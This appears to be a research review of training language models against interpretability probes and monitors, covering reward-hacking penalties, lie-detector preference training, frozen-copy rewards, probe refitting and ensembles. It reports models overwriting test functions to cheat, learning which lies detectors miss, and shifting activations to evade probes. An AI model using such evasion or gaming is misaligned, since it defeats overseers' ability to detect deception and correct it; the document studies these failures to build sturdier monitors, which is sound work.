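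In the collapsed model, pushing activations along the probe's direction improved accuracy by 8 points more than pushing them in a random direction. Before the collapse, there was no clear difference between the two. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the test had only about 100 cases and the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

The collapse did not occur when the checker stayed in the reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, which capped the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1. The model's first answers were 61% accurate, compared with 58% after training on the checker alone, but this difference was too small to be statistically reliable under their stricter analysis. The probe did no visible harm, but it added little because the checker already had the right answer.

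### Penalties against cheating on code

Developers more often want a probe to correct a reward that is mostly sound but has a loophole. *Steering RL Training* (2025) tests this on programming problems with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The model could earn full marks by replacing the function meant to test its code. Without intervention, it found the loophole in every run, and the trained models used it in 79% of evaluation answers.

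The probe in this study was linear and was trained on held-out problems from the same collection, including examples of this kind of cheating. Its penalty was as large as the reward for a correct solution, and no gradient passed through the probe. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet none of the three runs learned to cheat, and each produced at most three cheating answers out of roughly 51,000. With an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time and made random errors, one of three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating.

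The study also tried screening, which discards flagged answers instead of penalising them. In one of three runs with the probe, the network learned to cheat and the probe's accuracy fell sharply. Across all the runs in which the network learned to cheat, including those with a language-model judge, monitor accuracy fell about 16 points from start to end. These drops suggest evasion, but there were too few such runs to establish it.

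*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a larger follow-up, reported much less encouraging results. It used the same model and loophole, with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. Its main probe was trained on data from outside the coding environment and read activations from the network being trained. Under a plain penalty, most runs still learned to cheat, and the models ended up solving slightly fewer problems than before training. Artificial monitors that made random errors, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, did as well as or better than the probe, reversing the earlier result.

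Random errors are safer because a model can't learn to predict them. In this environment, a cheat earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. With a monitor that randomly misses one cheat in ten, the average is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average, so cheating gives no advantage. But if the probe always misses one kind of cheat, that kind earns the full 3.5, however accurate the probe is overall. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a penalty.

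The source of the probe's training data probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. When Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat, the probe suppressed cheating both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. This is consistent with *Steering RL Training*, whose successful probe was also trained on examples of the behaviour it had to catch.

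### Activations can move under a reward penalty too

Wong and colleagues also measured drift directly by passing the same answers through the trained and original networks and comparing the probe's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. With the main probe, the trained network's scores were 0.24 lower on average. The models first learned to write cheats that the probe missed, and their activations shifted only after cheating had become common. Wong and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, and conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to produce evasion in the activations. Other studies they cite, which deliberately reward models for getting past a monitor, have also found such shifts.

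The derivation remains correct, since it shows only that no term directly rewards this shift. But a side effect that repeatedly moves scores in the same direction can still do harm. The shift may happen because making flagged answers less likely weakens the internal features that helped produce them, including features that lie along w. The probe would then have less to detect in later cheats.

The screening results are consistent with this. Screening gives flagged answers no weight, so training never pushes against them, and Wong and colleagues found no drift in screened runs. In some of those runs, the network still learned to cheat through text that the probe missed. The penalty itself therefore seems to cause the drift, since learning to cheat is not enough to cause it.

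Across the experiments, a stronger monitoring signal went with less cheating (a correlation of −0.65) but also, more weakly, with larger falls in the probe's score (−0.24). At the strongest setting, which used a penalty proportional to the score at twice the usual weight, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs.

Good behaviour also doesn't prove that the monitor is intact. The probe fitted to earlier cheating runs prevented cheating in the seven new runs, but its scores still drifted down by 0.32, at least as much as the main probe's. In the repeated runs, its scores did not drift. A developer who saw only the low rate of cheating in the new runs would have no reason to suspect that the probe had become less likely to catch cheating.

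These results come from one small model, and the remedy did not work equally well on other tasks. In a medical chat environment, combining screening with a lower threshold and easier problems reduced agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses by 22 points. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the same combination reduced fabrication by only 9 points. The biography probe caught 68% of bad cases in its training data but about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

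### Preference labels can produce honesty or evasion

Using the probe only to label data makes its influence on the network less direct. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations for this purpose. Each contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts the facts. In one, a log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

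Cundy and Gleave fitted a linear lie detector to the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5% of the data. They then simulated human reviewers who like lies unless the detector exposes them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. These values determined how likely each answer in a pair was to be labelled as preferred, and the detector affected training only through these labels. DPO trained on the labelled pairs directly. For GRPO, they first trained a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then used it to score new answers from the network.

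The outcome depended on three conditions, the first of which was the detector's recall. GRPO produced mostly honest models when recall was high. When it fell below roughly 70% to 75%, more than 85% of the models' answers were lies. This is a much higher tipping point than simple arithmetic suggests. If a detector with recall r catches lies at random, a lie is worth

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

on average, which exceeds the 1 point for the truth only when r is below one third. The models began lying at much higher recall because they learned which lies the detector would miss.

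The training algorithm also mattered. With DPO, fewer than 25% of answers were lies at realistic levels of detector recall, and the share rose gradually as recall fell. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas GRPO has the model repeatedly generate new ones and reinforces those that score well. This exploration helped the model find the detector's weaknesses.

The third condition was the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model, which GRPO also controls through a coefficient β. With recall near 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as β increased. With recall near 90%, β made much less difference. The reference model had already been trained for honesty, so staying close to it favoured honest answers. A strong penalty would not help in the same way if the reference model were dishonest.

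The detector was sometimes still useful when training produced a deceptive model. In one case, GRPO with a detector of 57% recall produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of the lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

All the detector scores in this study came from the original model's activations. The failures therefore show that selecting text is enough to defeat a probe, even when drift cannot affect its score. They do not show whether the detector would still work on the trained models' own activations. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors with recall above 90%, training methods with little exploration, a strong tie to an honest reference model, and a separate monitor to check for evasion.

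### Reading a frozen copy of the original model

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied the frozen-copy route to hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions that call for long factual answers.

Gemma first writes an answer. One probe finds the factual claims in it, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the training system separately prompts the model to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it. The system then runs the trained model's response through a frozen copy of the original Gemma, and a reward probe uses the copy's activations to estimate whether the response has resolved the error. Retractions and corrections have separate reward probes.

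The reward is the probe's estimate multiplied by a legibility score and a relevance score, both of which the original Gemma assigns by reading the text. Reinforcement learning then updates the trained model but not the copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, provided the labels for fitting the probes. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini itself as the reward would have cost $344,000 for the first 300 steps instead of $3,800, or about 90 times as much.

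The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction came from correcting answers as the model wrote them rather than from making the model more truthful. Without the probes, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. Inserting retractions and corrections into answers made later claims more accurate, which contributed another 35 points, and the repairs themselves contributed 13. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each repair. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted repairs achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

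The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so it did not simply become vaguer.

Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 repairs, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The share of successful repairs was essentially the same. Goodfire's accompanying post, *Features as Rewards*, calls this "only a first data point".

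That caution is justified because the comparison used a single training run and tested only how the probes ranked repairs, not whether an alarm with a fixed threshold would still work. The probes that detect false claims were tested with a fixed threshold on the trained model. They caught 56% to 61% of hallucinations, and 85% to 88% of their alarms were correct. Without the equivalent figures for the original model, it is unclear whether training made the probes worse.

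Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps gradients out of the probe even when the probe reads the live network, so the frozen copy isn't needed for this, although Goodfire credits it with doing so. The copy does ensure that the same text always receives the same score, however far the trained model's activations drift, so drift can't earn a reward. The model can still find text that the probe misjudges, as Cundy and Gleave's results show. The legibility and relevance scores limit this to some extent, and the task may too, since retracting a doubtful claim is an easy and honest way to earn the reward. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still lead to evasion.

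The drawback of a frozen copy is that it receives only the new model's text. Suppose two models write the same false sentence, one by mistake and the other despite representing it as false. The copy computes the same activations for both, so the probe gives them the same score. For hallucinations this may not matter much, because the sentence is false either way. A deception monitor has to distinguish the two cases, and the difference is in the activations of the model that wrote the sentence. The copy also lacks anything the trained model has learned since the copy was made. To monitor what the new model computes, a developer has to apply the probe to that model's activations, which again exposes the probe to drift.

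## Does refitting the probe during training keep it valid?

Refitting the probe as the network changes is the obvious way to handle drift. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, tests this by training networks against frozen, co-trained and retrained probes. Networks trained against a frozen probe learned to score well on it while staying harmful. With either kind of refitting, they became much less harmful. A newly fitted probe could detect harmfulness after all three kinds of training, so refitting was not needed to keep harmfulness detectable. In experiments from 2018, however, a classifier co-trained with a network could fall to chance accuracy while the information it was meant to detect was still present.

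### The training loop

The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with no built-in moderation, and the Llama 3 8B model without refusals described earlier. The simplest version fits one linear probe to layer 19, using 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. After this initial fit of 5,000 steps, the network trains for 50 steps, each of which has four parts:

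1. The network writes answers of up to 256 tokens to eight harmful and eight benign prompts.
2. The probe scores the activation at every token of those answers.
3. While the probe stays fixed, one gradient step updates a LoRA adapter on the network to reduce the loss.
4. The updated network processes the 1,500 labelled answers again, and the probe trains on the new activations. A co-trained probe takes 2,000 steps, a retrained probe repeats the longer initial fit, and a frozen probe skips this part.

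The loss in the third part is

L = (1/|T|) Σ max(0, 1 + z(hₜ)) + β KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

where T contains every token of the new answers, to harmful and benign prompts alike. The first term is the hinge loss described earlier, and the second, the KL anchor, is the penalty for straying from the original model's next-token probabilities on ordinary requests. Its weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral. The anchor discourages the network from satisfying the probe by losing its general abilities, but it covers only benign requests.

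### What refitting changes

In the running example, benign text scores −2 and harmful text +2. Suppose the network's own harmful answers also score +2, and every refit brings the labelled examples back to −2 and +2. The table shows how different changes would affect the score and loss for the network's answers.

| Change in the network | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2, loss 3 | +2, loss 3 |
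| All activations shift by −3 along w | −1, loss 0 | +2, loss 3 |
| The harmful direction rotates by 90° | 0, loss 1 | +2, loss 3 |
| The network writes harmless answers instead | −2, loss 0 | −2, loss 0 |
| Only the network's own harmful answers shift by −3 | −1, loss 0 | −1, loss 0 |

A change that affects all text in the same way reduces the loss only until the next refit, whereas writing harmless answers reduces it permanently. Because other models wrote the labelled answers, refitting on them will not correct the error if the network comes to represent its own harmful answers differently (last row).

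The frozen probes failed in the way described in the second row. The mean scores of harmful and benign answers fell together, and within a few steps the mean for harmful answers had crossed the fixed boundary. The probe loss reached zero, but the networks' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful prompts. Harmfulness here is the StrongREJECT score, a language model's rating from 0 to 1 of how much usable help an answer gives.

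The two classes were still separable after the shift, so a new threshold would have restored much of the frozen probe's value as a monitor. None of the three regimes adjusts the threshold alone, so it is unknown whether doing so would also have been enough to improve the network's behaviour. Training might instead have rotated the harmful direction. The weights of the co-trained and retrained probes did rotate, by up to about 90° from the original probe's.

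### Refitting decided whether behaviour improved

For each run, the study selected the checkpoint that was least harmful on JailbreakBench among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's score on general benchmarks. It then tested these checkpoints on 40 other harmful requests from ClearHarm. Each table cell gives the harmfulness on those requests, followed by the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted to the same checkpoint at its best layer.

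| Model and training probe | Before training | Frozen | Co-trained | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.06 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.88 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.05 / 0.84 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.05 / 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.86 |

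Frozen probes reduced harmfulness a little. Refitted ones removed most of it, in all eight runs.

Retraining worked about as well as co-training. The co-trained probe gave lower harmfulness in three of the four pairs, but the margins are too small to rank the two methods. When the study scored the same checkpoints again for another test, the scores differed by as much as 0.16. The methods also differ in the amount of fitting, because a retrained single probe gets 5,000 fitting steps after each update and a co-trained one gets 2,000.

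One test did favour co-training. When the study applied a standard refusal-removal procedure to the selected checkpoints, harmfulness changed by between −0.03 and +0.07 in the co-trained versions but rose by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four retrained versions. This difference could be due to chance, since each condition had only one run.

The honesty experiment used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and probes on 16 layers at once. The labelled data came from models told to lie or to be honest. After at most 30 training steps, the study tested the network on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark in which a model first answers a plain question and is then pressured to contradict its answer. In one prompt, the model is told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented suppressed records and whistleblowers, while the trained one replied that the fossil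 evidence is overwhelming.

The share of answers consistent with the model's stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes, and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each checkpoint was chosen for its score on the same 100 prompts. They show that training against a co-trained probe can improve honesty, but not that refitting the probe caused the improvement, since there was no frozen probe for comparison.

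### The property stayed readable either way

The AUROC figures in the table support a different conclusion from the harmfulness scores. New probes reached 0.84 to 0.90 under every regime, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. After networks trained against a single frozen probe, a new probe detected harmfulness as well as probes had before training. Wehner and Fritz also found that fitting new probes restored detection after training against a probe.

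The study presents continued readability as evidence that training against probes need not undermine later monitoring. That is fair, but the readability cannot be credited to refitting. Refitting removed the incentive to shift the activations, so the network had to change what it wrote.

Refitted probes can still read the trained networks, but they fall well short of being good alarms. If the scores follow the normal distributions assumed earlier, an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 corresponds to a recall of about 18% to 30% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probes were no better before training, so the weakness comes partly from the task and its labels. On three other collections of harmful and benign text, new probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on the co-trained networks, never more than 0.06 below the original models. For honesty, new probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those used for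 fitting, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, compared with 0.73 for the original model. Training did little damage on MASK, because probes fitted to instructed lies were unreliable at detecting lies told under pressure even before training.

Reporting only the best layer also hides some damage. An earlier workshop version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reports that a new probe still separated harmful from benign activations at every layer. But the longer study fitted a new probe at each layer after each step, and these probes became less accurate at some later layers when the training probe was retrained from scratch. A developer who monitors only one of those layers could lose accuracy even if the best-layer figures above did not fall.

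### How far the result extends

The runs lasted only 50 steps of 16 answers, or 800 answers in total, far fewer than in ordinary reinforcement learning, and no network had more than 14 billion parameters. Longer training would create more opportunity for the change in the table's last row, where the network's own harmful answers move away from the labelled ones. The low StrongREJECT scores are good evidence that this did not happen here, because the judge scores the text without using the activations.

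Refitting the probe during training may not keep it valid. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a case in which a model fine-tuned to evade its monitor could also evade monitors refitted on its ordinary activations. Refitting can correct only errors that appear in the labelled data, and the September 2026 study used the same 1,500 labelled answers throughout.

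Some of the improvement in behaviour also came from a loss of ability. On harmful prompts, a large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, was the broken text mentioned earlier, such as one repeated sentence or a long list of bare numbers. A harmfulness judge scores such answers well. The loss function allows them because it specifies only which side of the boundary the activations must be on, and the KL anchor does not cover harmful requests. Answers in the honesty runs stayed coherent and relevant.

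The improvement did not last through later training either. The study fine-tuned four of the refitted Llama checkpoints on 400 harmless conversations, with no probe involved. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another, while Meta's original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary safety training, stayed at about 0.12. This may be because further fine-tuning easily overrides the small adapter that held the new behaviour, but the study did not test this.

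### When the co-trained classifier's own score misleads

All the evidence for readability comes from newly fitted probes rather than the ones used in training. Research on removing demographic information from neural networks shows why this matters. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the sentiment of tweets without encoding the author's race, for which the tweet's dialect served as a proxy. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict race from the network's internal representation h. The two trained together with opposing aims:

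adversary: minimise L_race
network: minimise L_sentiment − L_race

where L_race is the adversary's prediction error. A device called a gradient-reversal layer does this in a single pass. It leaves h unchanged on the way to the adversary, then multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back, so the same error signal improves the adversary and pushes the network to defeat it.

The data contained equal numbers of each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which suggested that the information about group membership was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the network and fitted a new classifier with the same architecture to the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets left out of the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the figure had been 64.5%. The pattern held for gender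 and age and for a second task, with new classifiers reaching between 57.3% and 63.1%.

Increasing the adversary's capacity or weight helped in some cases, as did using several adversaries, but nothing removed all the information. Restarting the adversary from scratch every few passes, which resembles retraining a probe, did no better than these remedies. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust an adversary's score during training without checking it against a separately trained classifier.

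The information survived, so a new probe could have found some of it. But the co-trained classifier was useless as a detector by then, even though it had been learning from the network's current activations all along. Continually updating a probe therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays valid.

Two differences may explain why the 2026 probes did better. First, Elazar and Goldberg's network could lower its loss only by changing how it represented a given tweet, whereas a language model trained against a probe can also change what it writes. Second, the 2026 loop gives a single co-trained probe 2,000 steps for each step of the network, whereas gradient reversal updates both at once, so the adversary may always have been slightly behind. No experiment has varied this ratio to find out how many steps a probe needs.

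Later work supports the advice to fit a new classifier but shows that its score may not hold on other data. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, repeated the gender and age experiments. On held-out tweets from the original collection, the new classifiers were right slightly more than 53% of the time. On most other collections of tweets, reviews and posts they were close to chance, although the age classifier reached 55% on blogs. Even without an adversary, accuracy on age fell from 68% on the original collection to about 51% elsewhere. The classifiers had mostly learned patterns peculiar to one sample. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they regard their finding as separate from the main claim that adversarial training can fail to remove information. The same problem applies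 to monitors, so a new probe needs testing on data from a different source, as the 2026 study did with its additional collections.

The original problem persists in much larger networks. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove patients' sex from networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. New probes could read sex with an AUROC of about 0.98 without any intervention and about 0.95 after adversarial training. It remained readable across eight adversary strengths and five random seeds, and non-linear probes recovered information that linear ones missed. Another method, which maps the representations of both sexes onto a common distribution, lowered the AUROC to between 0.60 and 0.64. So the information's survival is specific to adversarial training, and other training methods can make a property much harder to read.

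### Training the network to stay readable

Reversing the sign in the network's objective turns the adversary into a helper. Dingeto calls this method RECAP, for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It attaches small linear classifiers, called heads, to one layer of a language model and trains everything together to minimise

L_LM(θ) + w L_φ(h(θ), y)

Here L_LM is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, L_φ is the heads' error in predicting the labels y from the activation h, and w sets how much that error counts. The network and the heads are both trained to lower L_φ, so training does not reward the network for hiding the content. This is the opposite of training against a probe, and it is meant to preserve a readable signal without changing what the model does.

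Dingeto developed RECAP after a more obvious approach failed. That approach built on a technique for explaining activations, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Dingeto trained the network to move its activations closer to their reconstructions. At every strength of this objective, the activations lost content that probes had been able to read, and new probes could not recover it. The network predicted text as well as before, so nothing in its outputs showed that content had been lost.

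The collapse happens because a reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the reconstruction captures only the first coordinate, giving (3, 0). The easiest way to close the gap is to shrink the activation's second coordinate to zero, which erases whatever that coordinate encoded. RECAP avoids this by taking its labels from outside the network. In the main experiments, the labels recorded whether particular common words had appeared in the preceding text, which a program can check without human help.

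External labels do not rule out every shortcut. Most of the 512 target words were rare, so Dingeto's heads could achieve a low loss by always predicting "absent", which is right 99% of the time for a word that occurs in 1% of passages. The training loss was low, but new probes could recover no extra information. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed this and raised the AUROC of new probes to between 0.97 and 0.99. As with Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, which had made information look absent when it was present, only a separately fitted probe exposed the error.

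With RECAP, new probes read the chosen details of each story perfectly in all five runs of the small test models, whose frozen probes had decayed within 1,500 steps. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of that loss. In Pythia-160M, RECAP was the added objective described earlier, which made 64 common words readable. It raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, equivalent to a 1% fall in the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token. This increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, equivalent to a 13% to 18% fall in that probability. Words outside the chosen set did not become more readable.

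The gain lasts only while the extra objective remains. As described earlier, readability fell quickly after Dingeto dropped the heads. This happened even when the new training text resembled the old, so the cause was the missing objective rather than a change of subject. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. After 2,000 steps, new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 rather than about 0.80. Restoring readability later may be slower than maintaining it, since some heads learned almost nothing in their first 400 steps.

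RECAP preserves the content a probe needs, but these results do not show that it keeps the probe's direction fixed. All of Dingeto's figures come from newly fitted probes, so a developer using RECAP would still have to refit the monitor, or use the co-trained heads and check them separately. The tests also used small models and properties that a program can label, mostly with one run per setting. Nobody has tried the method on harmful intent or deception, where labels are scarce and disputed.

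A network can also store information without using it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the readable content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A network trained to keep a readable record of some property could therefore base its decisions on a separate representation. A probe that reads the record accurately on labelled examples might then miss a change in what the network does.

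## Do several probes last longer than one?

Experiments so far show no consistent benefit from adding probes. Refitting keeps a single probe up to date, whereas an ensemble relies on its probes not all failing together. Averaging their scores removes errors that differ from probe to probe, but training can move all the scores together.

### What averaging removes

Suppose K probes score the same case. Each score contains an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

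σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Adding probes shrinks only the second term. With ten probes and ρ = 0.1, the variance falls to 0.19σ², about the same as with five independent probes. With ρ = 0.8, it falls only to 0.82σ², and adding more probes cannot bring it below 0.8σ². The table applies this to probes that each have a d′ of 2.

| Number of probes | Correlation ρ | Variance of the average | d′ | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
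|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | σ² | 2.0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19σ² | 4.6 | 0.999 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.82σ² | 2.2 | 0.94 | 45% |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.80σ² | 2.2 | 0.94 | 46% |

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for the accuracy of combined models. Correlations can be high in practice. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) measured the errors of models that judge answer quality and found that averaging four judges reduced the variance only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. If the judges are equally noisy, ρ is about 0.56.

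### Why one shift can defeat every probe

The formula describes errors that vary from case to case. A shift in the network's activations changes the mean score, and averaging can't remove a change that all the probes share. If ten probes give harmful cases a mean score of +2 and training lowers every score by 3, the ensemble's mean falls to −1, just as a single probe's would. Raising an alarm when any probe fires doesn't help either, since nearly all the scores are below their thresholds.

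When linear probes read the same layer, their average score is

(1/K) Σ (wₖ·h + bₖ) = w̄·h + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the weights and offsets. The ensemble is therefore a single linear probe. It may be more accurate than its members, because averaging smooths out the quirks of their training data, but if it stays frozen, drift can damage it in the same way.

Probes that point in different directions offer limited protection, because they increase the distance the activations must move to lower every score but don't prevent the movement. Take ten weight vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.25 between each pair. If the activations move one unit against the mean of these vectors, all ten scores fall by 0.57. Lowering every score by 3 therefore takes a movement of 5.3 units, compared with 3 units for a single probe. A loss that passes through all the probes even pushes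 the activations against the mean, because its gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of all the probes whose loss is still above zero.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against 16 frozen non-linear probes left the networks at least as harmful as training against one frozen linear probe. The evidence on ordinary drift is less direct. Duan scored the five copies of each probe separately, so the results do not show whether their average would have survived fine-tuning better.

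### One probe or ten

Wehner and Fritz tested probe ensembles by training Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, to respond less toxically to toxic online comments. Their probes used layer 20 activations averaged over each response. They fitted each probe on a different set of 500 responses labeled by a text classifier.

They used the probes in two ways, one of which was preference training. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The response with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. With ten probes, the score was the average of their estimated probabilities of toxicity. As a baseline, they ranked the responses with the text classifier instead.

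For supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on 10,000 toxic comments, as it might when learning from unfiltered web text. The loss included a frozen probe's estimated probability of toxicity, so gradients passed through the probe. The ten-probe version used one probe at a time, switching on a fixed schedule.

After training, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes used in training, two probes held out from it, and two probes retrained on the new activations. The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the test prompts.

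| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
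| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

In preference training, ten probes appear to have preserved detection much better than one. In supervised fine-tuning, they made no difference to toxicity, and the held-out probes did no better than they did after training with one probe. Either way, training against probes did little damage to the ranking. Wehner and Fritz believe that the supervised penalty lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic responses together, and that a lower threshold would therefore restore much of the accuracy.

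They suggest that preference training rewards the network for keeping the features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers, but that labels from a text classifier do not. This is doubtful because in both cases the scores affect training only through the preference labels. Perhaps the pairs selected using the probe differ in ways the network already represents clearly, and training on them strengthens that representation, but the experiment does not test this.

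Another possible cause of the ten probes' advantage is that they had more training data. Together they learned from 5,000 labelled responses, while the single probe learned from 500. Wehner and Fritz did not compare the ensemble with one probe trained on all 5,000, so their result can't separate the effect of more probes from that of more data.

They also take the probes' average cosine similarity of 0.25 as evidence that the probes are unlikely to fail together. But probes with different weight vectors can still make closely correlated errors. Suppose each vector has length 1 and a component of 0.5 along a shared direction, and the remaining parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity is then 0.25. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 along the shared direction and 1 in every other direction, the shared direction contributes 2.25 of each score's total variance of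 3, so the errors have a correlation of 0.75.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can retrain the probe. The supervised results support this, since retrained probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.957 whether training had used one probe or ten. The preference results fit less well, because retrained probes reached 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 after training with ten. If that gap is real, training with the ensemble changed how clearly the network represents toxicity, which retraining a probe can't do.

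However, each condition had only one seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 14% and 15% is a single response. After training with the text classifier, the retrained probes had a lower AUROC than the held-out ones, 0.770 against 0.866. A probe fitted to the current network should normally do at least as well as an older one, so the retrained probes may have had too few toxic examples to learn from. None of these AUROCs is strong evidence for or against ensembles.

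### From 1 probe to 64

The September 2026 study varied the number of probes more widely, using a different kind of ensemble. This ensemble flags a token when any of its K probes gives a positive score, rather than averaging. During fitting, every benign token must fall on the safe side of all K boundaries, while each harmful token only has to trigger the probe assigned to it. The probes can therefore specialise in different kinds of harm, and together their boundaries enclose a region of acceptable activations.

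The study trained Mistral 7B against co-trained non-linear ensembles of 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 probes, keeping everything else the same. For each size, it plotted how harmful the network remained against how much general ability it retained. The curves largely overlapped, and only the 64-probe ensemble did slightly better. A single co-trained linear probe achieved a similar trade-off.

Using several probes had a mixed effect elsewhere in the study. With co-training, networks trained against 16 non-linear probes were less harmful than those trained against one linear probe. When the probes were instead retrained from scratch, this held for Mistral but was reversed for Llama. Before training, the ensembles detected harm no better than single probes, so greater initial accuracy does not explain their advantage under co-training.

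Both linear and non-linear ensembles did better on honesty than one linear probe per layer. The test used only 100 prompts, though, so chance could account for much of the difference. The non-linear ensemble beat the single probes in three of the benchmark's six categories and did worse in the other three. For example, its honesty score was higher on statistics (0.90 against 0.60) but lower on requests to write disinformation (0.33 against 0.50).

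These experiments mainly measure whether more probes make a better training signal. Ensembles preserved detection no better than a single probe, which matters more to a developer who wants a longer-lasting monitor. Newly fitted probes detected harmfulness slightly less well after training against 16 probes than after training against one, with AUROC lower by 0.02 to 0.04.

### Reward models reached the same limit earlier

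Similar questions arose earlier with reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. With enough reinforcement learning, the predicted rating can keep rising while the answers get worse.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

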